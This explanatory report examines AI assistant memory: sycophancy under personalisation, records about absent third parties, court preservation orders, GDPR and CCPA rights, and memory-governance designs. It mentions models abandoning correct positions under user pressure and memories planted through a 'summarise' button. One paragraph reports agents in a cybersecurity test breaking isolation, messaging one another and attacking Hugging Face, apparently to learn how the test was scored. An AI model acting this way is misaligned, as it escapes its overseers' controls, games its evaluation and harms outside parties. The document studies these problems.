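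Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, scored the tone and substance of answers separately. They gave nine models questions with or without a description of a simulated user's age, work and personality. On quarrels from the same Reddit forum, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 63.8 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure for placing responsibility was 50.3 per cent, so the models became warmer without changing their verdicts. In general personal advice, personalisation made them more likely to challenge how the user framed the problem.

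These results seem to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that memory profiles made models less willing to find fault. But their profiles came from real chats and included an instruction to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl used random descriptions and didn't tell the models what to do with them. Perhaps knowing who a user is doesn't necessarily change a model's verdict, but an instruction to tailor the answer can.

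Kelley and Riedl found that models were less independent in debates. Knowing about the user made models more open to the user's position in about 70 per cent of comparisons. In longer, ten-round arguments, one model, Qwen3 235B, gave up its position more often when the objections drew on personal experience, as "I know my own body" does. A description of the user alone made no significant difference to how often it did.

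The evidence on factual questions is mixed. Kelley and Riedl found no systematic effect from personalisation, and Bensal and colleagues found a small effect from memory. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a large effect in *MemSyco-Bench*, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74 per cent of factual questions correctly without memory and 56 to 63 per cent with various memory systems. The researchers had chosen memories that hinted at a wrong answer, which a random description of someone's age and personality wouldn't do.

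Xiang and colleagues also tested cases in which the assistant should use its memory. Instructing DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate improved its results by 31.6 per cent when a memory conflicted with evidence and the model could read the full history. But it reduced performance on requests for personal recommendations and advice by 13 to 21 per cent. Asking "Are you sure?" made the results worse on average with every memory system they tried. A developer who measured only sycophancy could easily adopt a fix that makes the assistant less likely to use what it remembers about its user when it should.

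Keeping a better record of conversations looks more promising than warning the model about its memories. In Bensal and colleagues' moral tests, telling the model that memories might be misconceptions reduced Mem0's switching rate from 41.0 to 26.5 per cent, but slightly worsened its recall on a separate test. Replacing the saved memories with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced the rate to 12.8 per cent and slightly improved recall. However, this method had no way to replace old information with new, so the summaries would probably accumulate contradictions over a year of use.

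A user can also insist that an assistant has a memory that never existed. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants agree with false claims about what they remember. If an assistant agreed and then saved the claim, the user's correction would make an accurate record false.

### People described in someone else's memory

The user can at least tell whether a memory about her is right, but memories also describe other people. The chatbot that kept raising Brian Del Rosario's divorce had stored information about his wife and three children. They have no page where they can check it, and any correction has to come through him.

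Suppose a manager complains to her AI assistant that a colleague, Priya, has missed another deadline, without mentioning that she changed the brief twice. The assistant saves "Priya is unreliable with deadlines". In December the manager asks for help with Priya's appraisal, and the assistant's draft recommends closer supervision. If the manager has forgotten her complaint, she may take the draft as independent confirmation of what she already thought. Priya sees the appraisal but not the saved note, so she can't correct the note.

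Children are in an even weaker position. Suppose a father tells his assistant that his son is lazy about reading, when the boy needs glasses. For months, the assistant gives homework advice meant for a lazy child. The father would gladly correct the memory if he knew it was wrong. His son can't dispute it because he doesn't know it exists.

Leaving out the source of a claim, as agents did in a quarter of Mao and colleagues' runs, is especially harmful when only one user can correct the memory. The wording "The manager says Priya missed a deadline" at least shows that Priya's account may differ.

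People have always complained to friends and diaries about someone who wasn't there to reply. But a friend may know Priya or ask what happened, and a diary, unlike an AI system, can't write appraisals. Some indirect evidence also suggests that one-sided advice harms the absent person. Kelley and Riedl cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers left users more convinced they had behaved well and less willing to repair a conflict. That finding concerns sycophancy in general rather than memory.

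Smart-home devices raise a similar problem because they record visitors as well as owners. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) checked whether the privacy policies of 20 brands acknowledged that their products may collect data about such people, and gave only partial credit to policies that mentioned only children. A camera at least records what a visitor did, while an assistant's memory of Priya contains only what her manager said about her.

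Giving people access to what other users' assistants store about them would be dangerous. Someone planning to leave a violent partner may describe him to an assistant, and he must not be able to read that description. The assistant can be fairer to absent people without exposing the user, for example by recording whose version of events it has and asking what the other person would say before it assigns blame.

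### The case for the user's authority

The user still has a strong claim to the final say. She knows whether she is married, what she can afford and how much her knee hurts, and neither the developer nor the model has a better source. She is also free to choose an assistant that shares her outlook, as people do with newspapers, churches and friends. Few would think it wrong for a religious user to want one that shares her faith. Without that choice, she would get the developer's default, which isn't neutral either. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models' answers to everyday questions were almost all secular.

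The argument from knowledge covers only the user's own life. It gives the manager no special knowledge of why Priya was late.

The argument from freedom applies more widely, but it depends on the user having made a choice. The students in Jain and colleagues' study never asked for a more approving assistant, and some models became more approving after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the students. An agent that stores a user's passing opinion as a settled preference overstates how sure she was, so it isn't deferring to her either.

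A user's choice in one area also doesn't apply to every other area. A user who wants her faith reflected in a reply about grief may not want it to influence advice about her blood pressure. Mao and colleagues included tasks in which the later questions were in a different domain from the claim. The answers still relied on the claim in 43.4 per cent of runs when the agent had saved it, compared with 17.8 per cent when it hadn't.

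The runner's own wishes can also conflict. She may want both to race this October and to still be running in twenty years. An assistant that follows her latest correction will favour whichever she wants more that day. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, and had a simulated user argue for the preference over ten rounds. The model's responses increasingly favoured the preference, more often when the user appealed to personal experience.

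Jain and colleagues suggest giving users more control over how models use personal context, according to Penn State, where two of them work. If this only means more ways to edit the memory, the same person still makes every correction. It would help more if the runner could ask about October twice, once with the system's memory of her and once without, and compare the answers. If she reads both and still decides to race, that is her decision, because she will live with the result. The manager can't claim the same authority over the appraisal, because Priya will live with its consequences.

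## How employers, parents, courts and data laws override the user

The runner can decide whether to race on a doubtful knee, but she may not control the record of that decision. If she uses the assistant through her job, an administrator controls its memory settings. If she deletes a chat, a court can order the developer to keep it. Data protection laws can help her, though, by giving her rights to see, correct and erase what a company holds, whatever its settings page offers.

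### Administrators and parents

The owners and administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can manage its memory settings and choose which members may use them. OpenAI advises members who can't find a setting to ask their administrator. In healthcare and other regulated workspaces, the newest memory system is off by default. It also isn't covered by the contract that American health privacy law requires before a company handles patients' records, so staff shouldn't enter patient information while using it. OpenAI asks administrators to tell members this before enabling the feature.

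Administrators also decide how long OpenAI keeps content from its Enterprise and Edu versions, while in the Team version each member decides (Lightcap, 2025, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*). Enterprise customers can export their members' conversations through OpenAI's Compliance API.

Employers have good reasons to want these powers, since they may have to keep business records and are answerable for patients' data. But those reasons apply to work, not to personal matters. If the runner fills in her insurance form with her employer's assistant, it will have a record of her torn ligament that her employer may be able to read.

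Parents have narrower powers. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can manage the teenager's memory settings. OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025) that parents could turn memory off but couldn't read the chats. It would alert parents in rare cases, when its systems and human reviewers found signs of a serious risk to the teenager. Either the parent or the teenager could unlink the accounts, and OpenAI would tell the parent if the teenager did.

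### Safety uses that continue when memory is off

Turning memory off doesn't stop every use of earlier conversations. OpenAI says it may still use limited context in "rare, high-risk situations", even in temporary chats. It treats this as separate from personalisation, so no memory setting controls it. On its help page, OpenAI describes the exception but doesn't define a high-risk situation or promise to tell users when one has occurred.

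Without the exception, someone planning to hurt people could switch off the record that might reveal the plan. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The company didn't tell the police because it judged that the material fell short of an "imminent and credible" risk. The attacker later used a second account.

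The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the failure to alert the police. These cases give every developer a reason to examine more conversations and report more of them. Some of those reports would be about novelists, frightened people and teenagers making bad jokes. Turning memory off would not protect these people, so they depend on the developer's threshold for reporting, which OpenAI sets for itself.

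### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, so some possible evidence was disappearing.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still didn't know whether OpenAI would do so without a court order. Her *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. This applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

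OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations, and that a small number of deleted ones would add little. In a second *Order* three days later, Wang replied with a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such users delete more than others, the remaining chats give a misleading picture.

Suppose that one chat in 10,000 reproduces an article, and that users delete half of those chats but only 5 per cent of the rest. The share among the surviving chats is then

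(0.0001 × 0.5)/(0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.95) ≈ 1 in 19,000

A sample of the surviving chats would make the problem look about half as common as it was, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

No one had shown that users deleted chats because they might be infringing copyright. When the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June, he called it a "permissible inference" that some would do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Several users tried to join the case to object, but the court refused because they weren't parties to it.

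Wang's concern was reasonable, but her order covered far more than that concern required. In the example above, about one deleted chat in 1,000 contains an article, so a random sample of a million deleted chats would include about 1,000 with articles. That would be enough to measure how deleted chats differ from surviving ones. The newspapers could object that a sample wouldn't preserve every infringement, but Wang herself had invited the parties to suggest limits on the order, or a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the others.

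The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose text OpenAI never stores. Ordinary users therefore had the least protection, and they were also in the weakest position to negotiate special terms.

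Lightcap wrote that OpenAI stored the chats separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them, so the chats couldn't influence ChatGPT's answers.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts associated with about 90 web domains, many of them news sites, wherever the users lived.

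OpenAI later claimed that it had "restored our users' control over their private chats", which overstates its role. It had lost before both judges, and the duty ended through an agreement with the newspapers that left months of deleted chats in storage. If the runner lived in Ohio and had deleted her marathon chat that summer, OpenAI could still be holding it. If she lived in Oslo, the agreement would no longer require OpenAI to keep it. A user who presses delete is asking the company to erase a chat, which it can do only if no court has ordered it to keep the chat.

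### Twenty million chats for the other side

The newspapers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million with names and other private details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI proposed instead to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works.

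Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own admission, more than 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed their work. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. But OpenAI also argued that its use of the articles was fair, a defence that depends partly on what people generally do with ChatGPT. Chats that copied none of the articles could therefore also be evidence, and might help OpenAI.

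Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the chats (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). He considered the smaller sample, the removal of private details and a court order restricting use of the material sufficient protection. OpenAI relied on an earlier case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, but Stein replied that ChatGPT users had given the company their data voluntarily.

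He was right that this differs from a wiretap. But the runner told ChatGPT about her knee to get advice, which doesn't mean she agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the chat. Removing her name may not protect her privacy, since a chat that describes her town, her race, her injury and her job could identify her to anyone who knows her.

OpenAI complied, and in March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two orders together cover up to 108 million logs, compared with the 120 million the plaintiffs had asked for.

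On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for misrepresenting its ability to search its data. One of their lawyers accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence", and OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI denied violating the preservation order. The penalties could include a ban on using the 20 million chats in its defence. A developer can thus be accused in court of keeping too little data, as well as face objections from users that it kept too much.

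The copyright question itself was still open on 2 November 2026, and the publishers were waiting for a ruling that could decide it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Courts can also make chats public. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI asked Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, to keep the attacker's conversations sealed. She refused on 3 December 2026, citing the public's right to see court records. She let the parties hide only one name and practical instructions for making weapons, and set 8 December as the date for filing the rest.

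### What European law lets a user demand

The GDPR applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as well as in the EU. It gives people rights against any company that decides why and how their personal data are used. A company normally has a month to respond to a request. Four of these rights matter most here, and their effects depend on where an assistant keeps the information.

| Right | Saved memory | Derived summary | Log | Weights |
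|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the entry | A copy, including the system's guesses | A copy of the chats | Disputed |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Edit the entry | Edit the line and keep the next rewrite from restoring it | Limited, because a transcript can accurately record a false remark | Disputed |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete the entry | Delete the line and stop the system from deriving it again | Delete the chat, unless an exception applies | Disputed |
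| Portability (Article 20) | Covers what the user supplied | Mostly excludes conclusions the system drew | Covers the user's own messages | Hard to apply |

The right of access covers more than the memory pages in today's products. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a copy must faithfully reproduce all the personal data. A high-level summary that leaves out details, like ChatGPT's, doesn't by itself meet that standard. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, the five assistants' memory pages showed fewer than half of the stored attributes, so a formal request may be worth making.

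Rectification is easiest with a saved memory such as "User is training for a marathon", which is a separate statement about an identifiable person. The user can show that it is out of date, and the company can replace it without affecting anyone else. A derived summary needs more care, because a background process could reread the original chats and add the outdated claim again.

The right of rectification applies differently to logs. In 2017 the Court of Justice decided that the exam answers of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to correct wrong answers after the exam. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the record, and his script was meant to show what he knew that day. By the same reasoning, the runner's March transcript is accurate because she did say that she was training. If she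 wants it removed, she can request erasure instead.

The right to erasure has conditions and exceptions. For example, a company must erase data it no longer needs or has used unlawfully, but it may keep data it needs for a legal claim or to meet a duty under EU or member-state law. An American court order isn't such a duty, so OpenAI faced a conflict in 2025 between an order to keep chats and European erasure rules. The agreement that released European chats from the order gives no reason, but this conflict would be a natural reason.

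The right to data portability lets people move the data they have given one service to another. European regulators interpret this as covering data collected by observing a person's activity, but not what a company infers from it. ChatGPT users asked for only about one in twenty of their saved memory entries, and the model chose the wording of the rest. The right therefore applies more clearly to a user's chats than to the memory made from them.

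The Nowak decision also matters for people described in what an assistant remembers for someone else. If an examiner's comment on a script is the candidate's personal data, a manager's stored note that Priya is unreliable is very likely Priya's personal data. Priya could ask the employer for it, though she would first have to suspect that it exists. Under the GDPR, giving someone a copy must not harm the rights of others, which should protect a woman who has told an assistant that she plans to leave a violent partner if that partner requests a copy.

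In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would narrow the definition of personal data and confirm that companies may rely on their legitimate interests to train AI systems under certain conditions. The changes would also let a company refuse a request that abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting the person's data. This could affect research, because a company might call it an abuse to request records in order to donate them, as the people in Dash and colleagues' study did with their ChatGPT records.

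### False statements in the weights

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* adds that the company couldn't say where the information came from or what ChatGPT stored about individuals.

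This account of the technology is plausible. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the wrong date happens to be the most probable. Its weights contain no field for a date of birth. A developer can train it to answer "When was she born?" correctly and still get a wrong answer to "How old was she in 2010?" Blocking the question hides the error but doesn't supply the right date.

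A more serious case followed in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered his children. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, the answer also said he had received a 21-year sentence, and it mixed these false claims with clearly identifiable facts about him. He and noyb filed a complaint asking the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to eliminate the false results, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*.

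By then ChatGPT searched the web before answering and no longer called him a murderer. OpenAI said the complaint concerned an earlier version and that searching made such errors less likely. When noyb announced the complaint, it said the false information was still in the system, as Dawn (2025) reports.

The evidence for that last claim is weak. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other assistants and couldn't reproduce the answer. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory was off during the conversation, which would rule out a stored memory as the source. But without the full chat, outsiders can't tell whether Holmen's earlier messages influenced the answer. The model may also have invented the murders while generating the answer, in which case there was never a false record to correct.

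European regulators don't fully agree on whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's regulator argued that a language model doesn't store such data. On this view, Holmen could demand a correction to ChatGPT's answers but not to the model. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national regulators together, was more cautious. It said a developer can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract those data from it, and that regulators have to judge each case. It added that regulators could order a company to erase a model as a penalty for unlawful training.

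For someone in Holmen's position, the answers matter more than the theory, and a reliable correction to every answer would probably satisfy him. But the developer can ensure this only while it runs the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's web search or filters. In May 2024 a task force of the same European board said that warning users that ChatGPT makes mistakes helps them but doesn't satisfy the GDPR's requirement of accuracy.

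### California's rules on deletion

Since January 2025, California's privacy law, the CCPA, has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A Californian whose details a model repeats therefore doesn't have to argue over whether they count as personal information, though the law doesn't explain how a developer should remove them.

Its right to deletion is also narrower because it covers only information that a business has collected from the consumer. That clearly includes the runner's messages but may not include the system's own conclusion that she "prefers high-carbohydrate dinners", although she could still ask to see that conclusion and have it corrected. A business normally has 45 days to respond and can refuse on several grounds, including a legal duty to keep the information.

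A second California law, the Delete Act, lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data. Data brokers are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. They had to begin processing these requests on 1 August 2026. The runner's request wouldn't reach the company behind her assistant, because she deals with that company directly.

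### Records that investigators need

Other rules require companies to keep records. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The companies that supply and use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and evaluating workers, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that plans dinners isn't normally high-risk, but a system built to write appraisals like Priya's probably is.

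Investigators of AI incidents need the agents' messages as well as a list of events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Investigators could hardly have worked that out if someone had deleted the messages.

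In smaller incidents, too, a user who deletes a memory that a company planted through a "summarise" button may destroy the evidence of who planted it.

But test records rarely contain private information, so a developer can keep them for years without overriding a user's request. The conflict is more serious when an agent acts for a person and its record includes her emails, health information and arguments.

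One compromise is to remove deleted material from everything the assistant can use, but keep a copy for a limited time in a separate log that only investigators can open. OpenAI already does something similar by keeping logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. This compromise doesn't satisfy a user who deleted an entry because she didn't want anyone to have it, so the developer should tell her about the copy and when it will expire.

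It is hard to decide how long to keep deleted records. Thirty days would be enough to investigate a planted memory that a user noticed within a week or two, but it would have been far too short in the Tumbler Ridge case, where about eight months passed between the closure of the first account and the attack. Keeping every user's deleted chats for eight months in case of such an attack would be excessive. A developer could instead set a short default and extend it only for records connected with a specific event, such as closing an account over threats of violence, with a written reason and a new expiry date.

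A court could override both the expiry date and the limits on access. In 2025 Wang's order suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion for more than four months, and in 2026 the other side in the lawsuit received chats that OpenAI hadn't chosen to share. A short expiry still helps, because a court can preserve only what exists when it makes the order. If users delete the same amount every day, a log that keeps entries for 30 days contains a sixth as much as one that keeps them for 180 days.

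The developer could also keep less in each record. Many questions about memory can be answered by knowing only when the system saved an entry, whether the user, the model or a web page supplied it, and which answers used it. A log could keep those facts for six months and the text itself for 30 days. In the runner's case, investigators could still establish in August that an entry from March had shaped her dinner menu, even if the log no longer contained the word "marathon".

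## Ways to divide control over memory and correction

A log that records who supplied an entry and which answers used it lets investigators explain a mistake afterwards. The same record can support earlier controls, such as automatic checks, user approval or a way to undo a bad rewrite. These controls apply to different steps of the memory cycle and give power to different people.

| Proposal | Steps it governs | Who gains power | Main cost | Trial with real users |
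|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Saving and retrieval | Whoever sets the rules, usually the developer | Delay, and rejection of genuine changes | None |
| Original log and version history | Rewriting and correction | Whoever can read the log and order a reversal | More stored data | None |
| Approval by the user | Saving, rewriting and retrieval | The user | Her time and attention | 132 people in an experiment, nine developers for a week |
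| Memory the user holds | Storage and part of retrieval | The user, and whoever runs the store | More copies of errors and private data | Still at the design stage |
| Independent audit | All of them, after the fact | The auditor | Outsiders' access to private records | Memory only |

### Checks before writing and before retrieval

An assistant can check a proposed memory before saving it and check a saved one before using it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes SSGM, a framework with a gate at each point.

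The write gate compares each proposed entry with a protected set of core facts and rejects any entry that contradicts them. The read gate takes the entries that best match the question and removes those that the person asking may not see, along with those that have gone stale. It measures freshness as

w = exp(-(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the system last retrieved the entry successfully, η sets how quickly entries fade, and κ sets whether most of the fading comes early or late. The gate drops an entry once w falls below a threshold.

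Both gates could keep the runner's outdated marathon entry in use. If the system treats her marathon as a core fact, the write gate rejects "I no longer run" as a contradiction. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this risk with the example of a user who changes address, but they leave open how a system could tell a real change from an error. At the read gate, t restarts every time the system retrieves the entry, so an assistant that consults it for every dinner menu keeps t low, however long ago she stopped running.

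SSGM is a set of principles without a working system. Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, built some of the checks on retrieval. Their program gives each candidate memory a score:

score = similarity × R^λ × (1 + βU)

Similarity measures how well the entry matches the question, and U is a trust score. R comes from a formula for scheduling flashcards, R = 1/(1 + (19/9)(t/S)), where t is the entry's age and S is its "stability", roughly how long it should last. λ and β depend on the type of question. λ is 0 for questions of fact, so age doesn't matter, and 1 for questions that need reasoning, so age counts fully.

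Suppose the memory of the marathon matches a question about dinner with a similarity of 0.8, and its age equals its stability, so R is 0.32. Ignoring trust, the memory scores 0.8 if the program classifies the question as factual and 0.26 if it classifies it as reasoning. The runner never sees this classification, but it could determine whether she gets the pasta.

The trust scores make this worse for her. After each answer, the program looks for words that the answer shares with the memories, and raises the trust score of any memory the answer seems to have used, without checking whether the answer was right. Each use closes about 60 per cent of the gap between the current score and 1, so two bad menus based on the marathon memory would raise its score from 0.5 to 0.92. But if she mentioned a torn ligament once and no answer has used that memory, its R would fall below 0.3 after about 66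 days, given a stability of 60 days. The clean-up process may then delete it.

Kumar and colleagues have planned but not yet built the parts that might help her most: a filter on what gets written to memory, a rule for settling contradictions by the source's authority and recency, and a way to delete an entry along with every summary made from it.

MemArchitect's test results are mixed too. Kumar and colleagues report an average gain of 7.45 percentage points on questions about long conversations, but this figure combines comparisons with two other systems. MemArchitect beat SimpleMem in all four categories, scoring 93 to 96 per cent, though these scores may be generous because the small model that wrote the answers also graded them. Against MemOS, MemArchitect did worse, averaging about 44 per cent to MemOS's 57, and 27.1 per cent to 72.0 on questions about time. Kumar and colleagues attribute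 the loss to pruning, which removed details such as dates that came up only once.

### Keeping a way back

Some errors will pass any check, so a system also needs a way to reverse them. SSGM keeps both an active memory, which the system can rewrite, and a log of original observations, which it can only add to. The system periodically compares the two and corrects the active memory. In Lam and colleagues' example, "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the assistant recommends ghost pepper wings. The log would still contain the word "mild", so the system could use it to correct the memory.

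They also calculate how much restoring the memory from the log could help. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, 100 rewrites can add a total error of up to 100ε. If the system restores the memory after every ten rewrites, the total stays below about 10ε, plus any error left after restoration. The calculation assumes that restoration works, which is the hard part. The log also contains only what the system observed, so it wouldn't include an injury that the runner never mentioned.

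A log is of little use if nobody can tell which entries came from which observations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sets out five requirements, together called verifiable memory governance, and ways to test each.

| Requirement | What the system must do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Save entries only from an identified source with permission to write them | Try to plant entries with known attacks |
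| Provenance visibility | Let an authorised auditor trace each entry through every merge and summary to its origin | Compare the record with a history the tester controls |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | Return only entries that the person asking may see | Ask the same questions under different identities |
| Rollbackability | Restore an earlier state without undoing later deletions | Restore a saved state and compare it with the original |
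| Verified forgetting | Keep the chance of recovering deleted content below a stated limit | Ask for the content directly, in other words and over several turns |

None of these requirements ensures that an entry is true. Write authorisation establishes who supplied the marathon entry and whether they had permission, and Lin and colleagues accept that a system must check the facts separately before it acts. They also require memory to remain useful for permitted tasks, which is sensible because a system could otherwise do well on several of the tests by remembering almost nothing.

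When a system records where each memory came from, deleting a little source material can erase many memories. The survey describes LinEra, a system that links each new memory to everything its writer could see at the time. In a test on ten long conversations, forgetting 1 per cent of the turns erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it had worked from four turns at a time. A developer who wants thorough deletion without losing so many memories should therefore build them from short passages.

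Most of the survey's authors work at MemTensor, a company that builds memory for AI systems, and some of them helped create MemOS. In their comparison, MemOS already describes features for provenance and rollback, while its rival Mem0 leaves rollback unspecified. The authors disclose their connection to MemOS and say that its features still need testing. The survey's five requirements are a useful checklist regardless of that connection.

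### One wrong memory, from proposal to rollback

In the invented case of the runner, repeated rewriting turned her torn ligament into "limited mobility". Suppose her assistant meets all five requirements and also has a write gate. On 10 September, its background process proposes a new entry, "User has limited mobility and needs step-free places", based on an older entry about her knee and a chat in which she looked for a hotel for her father.

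The entry passes write authorisation because both sources are her own. It also passes the write gate, since limited mobility doesn't contradict a knee injury. The system saves it with a version number and links to both sources.

In November she asks for ideas for a weekend in the hills. The system retrieves the entry because it is hers, recent and relevant, and the assistant suggests a scenic railway. This time the assistant cites the memory it used. She follows the link to the chat about her father's hotel and reports the mistake.

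The simplest remedy is to restore the state saved on 1 September, but she has used the assistant since then.

| Item | 1 September | November, before rollback | After rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't run because of a knee injury" | Present | Replaced | Present |
| "Has limited mobility" | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Notes from a chat about a job interview | Present | Gone, because she deleted them in October | Still gone |
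| "Is vegetarian" | Absent | Present | Absent |

Lin and colleagues write the rule for a correct rollback as

L(rollback(M, t₀)) = P(L(M₀))

M₀ is the memory at the earlier time t₀, L selects the part that the assistant can use, and P applies every deletion and withdrawal of permission since t₀. P keeps the interview notes out. It doesn't preserve "is vegetarian", so the system has to recover that from the log or she will get recipes with meat.

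The restored entry about her knee is also out of date. An earlier rewrite dropped her physio's estimate that she might not be able to run "until autumn", so the system should go back to her June message and ask her whether she is running again.

A more selective repair would remove only the mobility entry and anything the system derived from it, such as "prefers museums to walks". This depends on finding all the derived entries. The survey describes an experiment in which agents learned new skills from harmful old ones. Deleting the original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also deleting the skills learned from them recovered more, but not all of it. Repairing the memory would not refund railway tickets the assistant had already bought.

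### Asking the user first

The automatic checks all let the mobility entry through, and the runner caught it two months later. If the assistant had shown her the entry in September, she could have rejected it then.

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind built for software developers who work with AI coding agents. Before each task, the system lists the memories it proposes to save. The developer accepts, edits or dismisses each one and decides whether it applies to one session, one project or all her work. The system also suggests memories from her other projects and flags entries that look stale or contradictory. It then lists the memories it would give the agent, with a note on how the agent should use each, and waits for her approval.

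The agent cites memories as it uses them, and the developer can stop it at any citation. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation checks whether the agent followed each memory and reports the results. In one example, a shop's rule is to store prices in whole cents, and the check finds that the agent wrote a charge of $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250. The check runs on the same model as the agent, so it may miss errors that come from a shared misunderstanding.

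The researchers tested MemoSync with 132 people who had used AI coding tools, divided into three equal groups. One group used MemoSync. In the second, the agent saved memories automatically and showed a summary of them. In the third, the participant and the agent shared a plain text file that either could edit. Everyone used the same coding agent to build parts of two rental websites over four sessions.

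| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the finished websites | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Match between stored text and what the user wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy of the user's beliefs about the stored text | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Times the user inspected memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times the user approved or changed memory | 25.3 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

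People with the shared file could read and edit everything in it, but had the least accurate idea of what it contained. Access to a complete record is evidently a poor substitute for help finding the parts that matter.

The better websites are good evidence that the whole system helped with this kind of work. It is less clear that better memory was the reason, because MemoSync's users were already ahead in the first session, when they had no earlier session to draw on. Zhang and colleagues think the system picked up useful requirements from the start. The reviews may also have made people think harder about what they wanted. The experiment compared complete systems, so it can't separate these effects.

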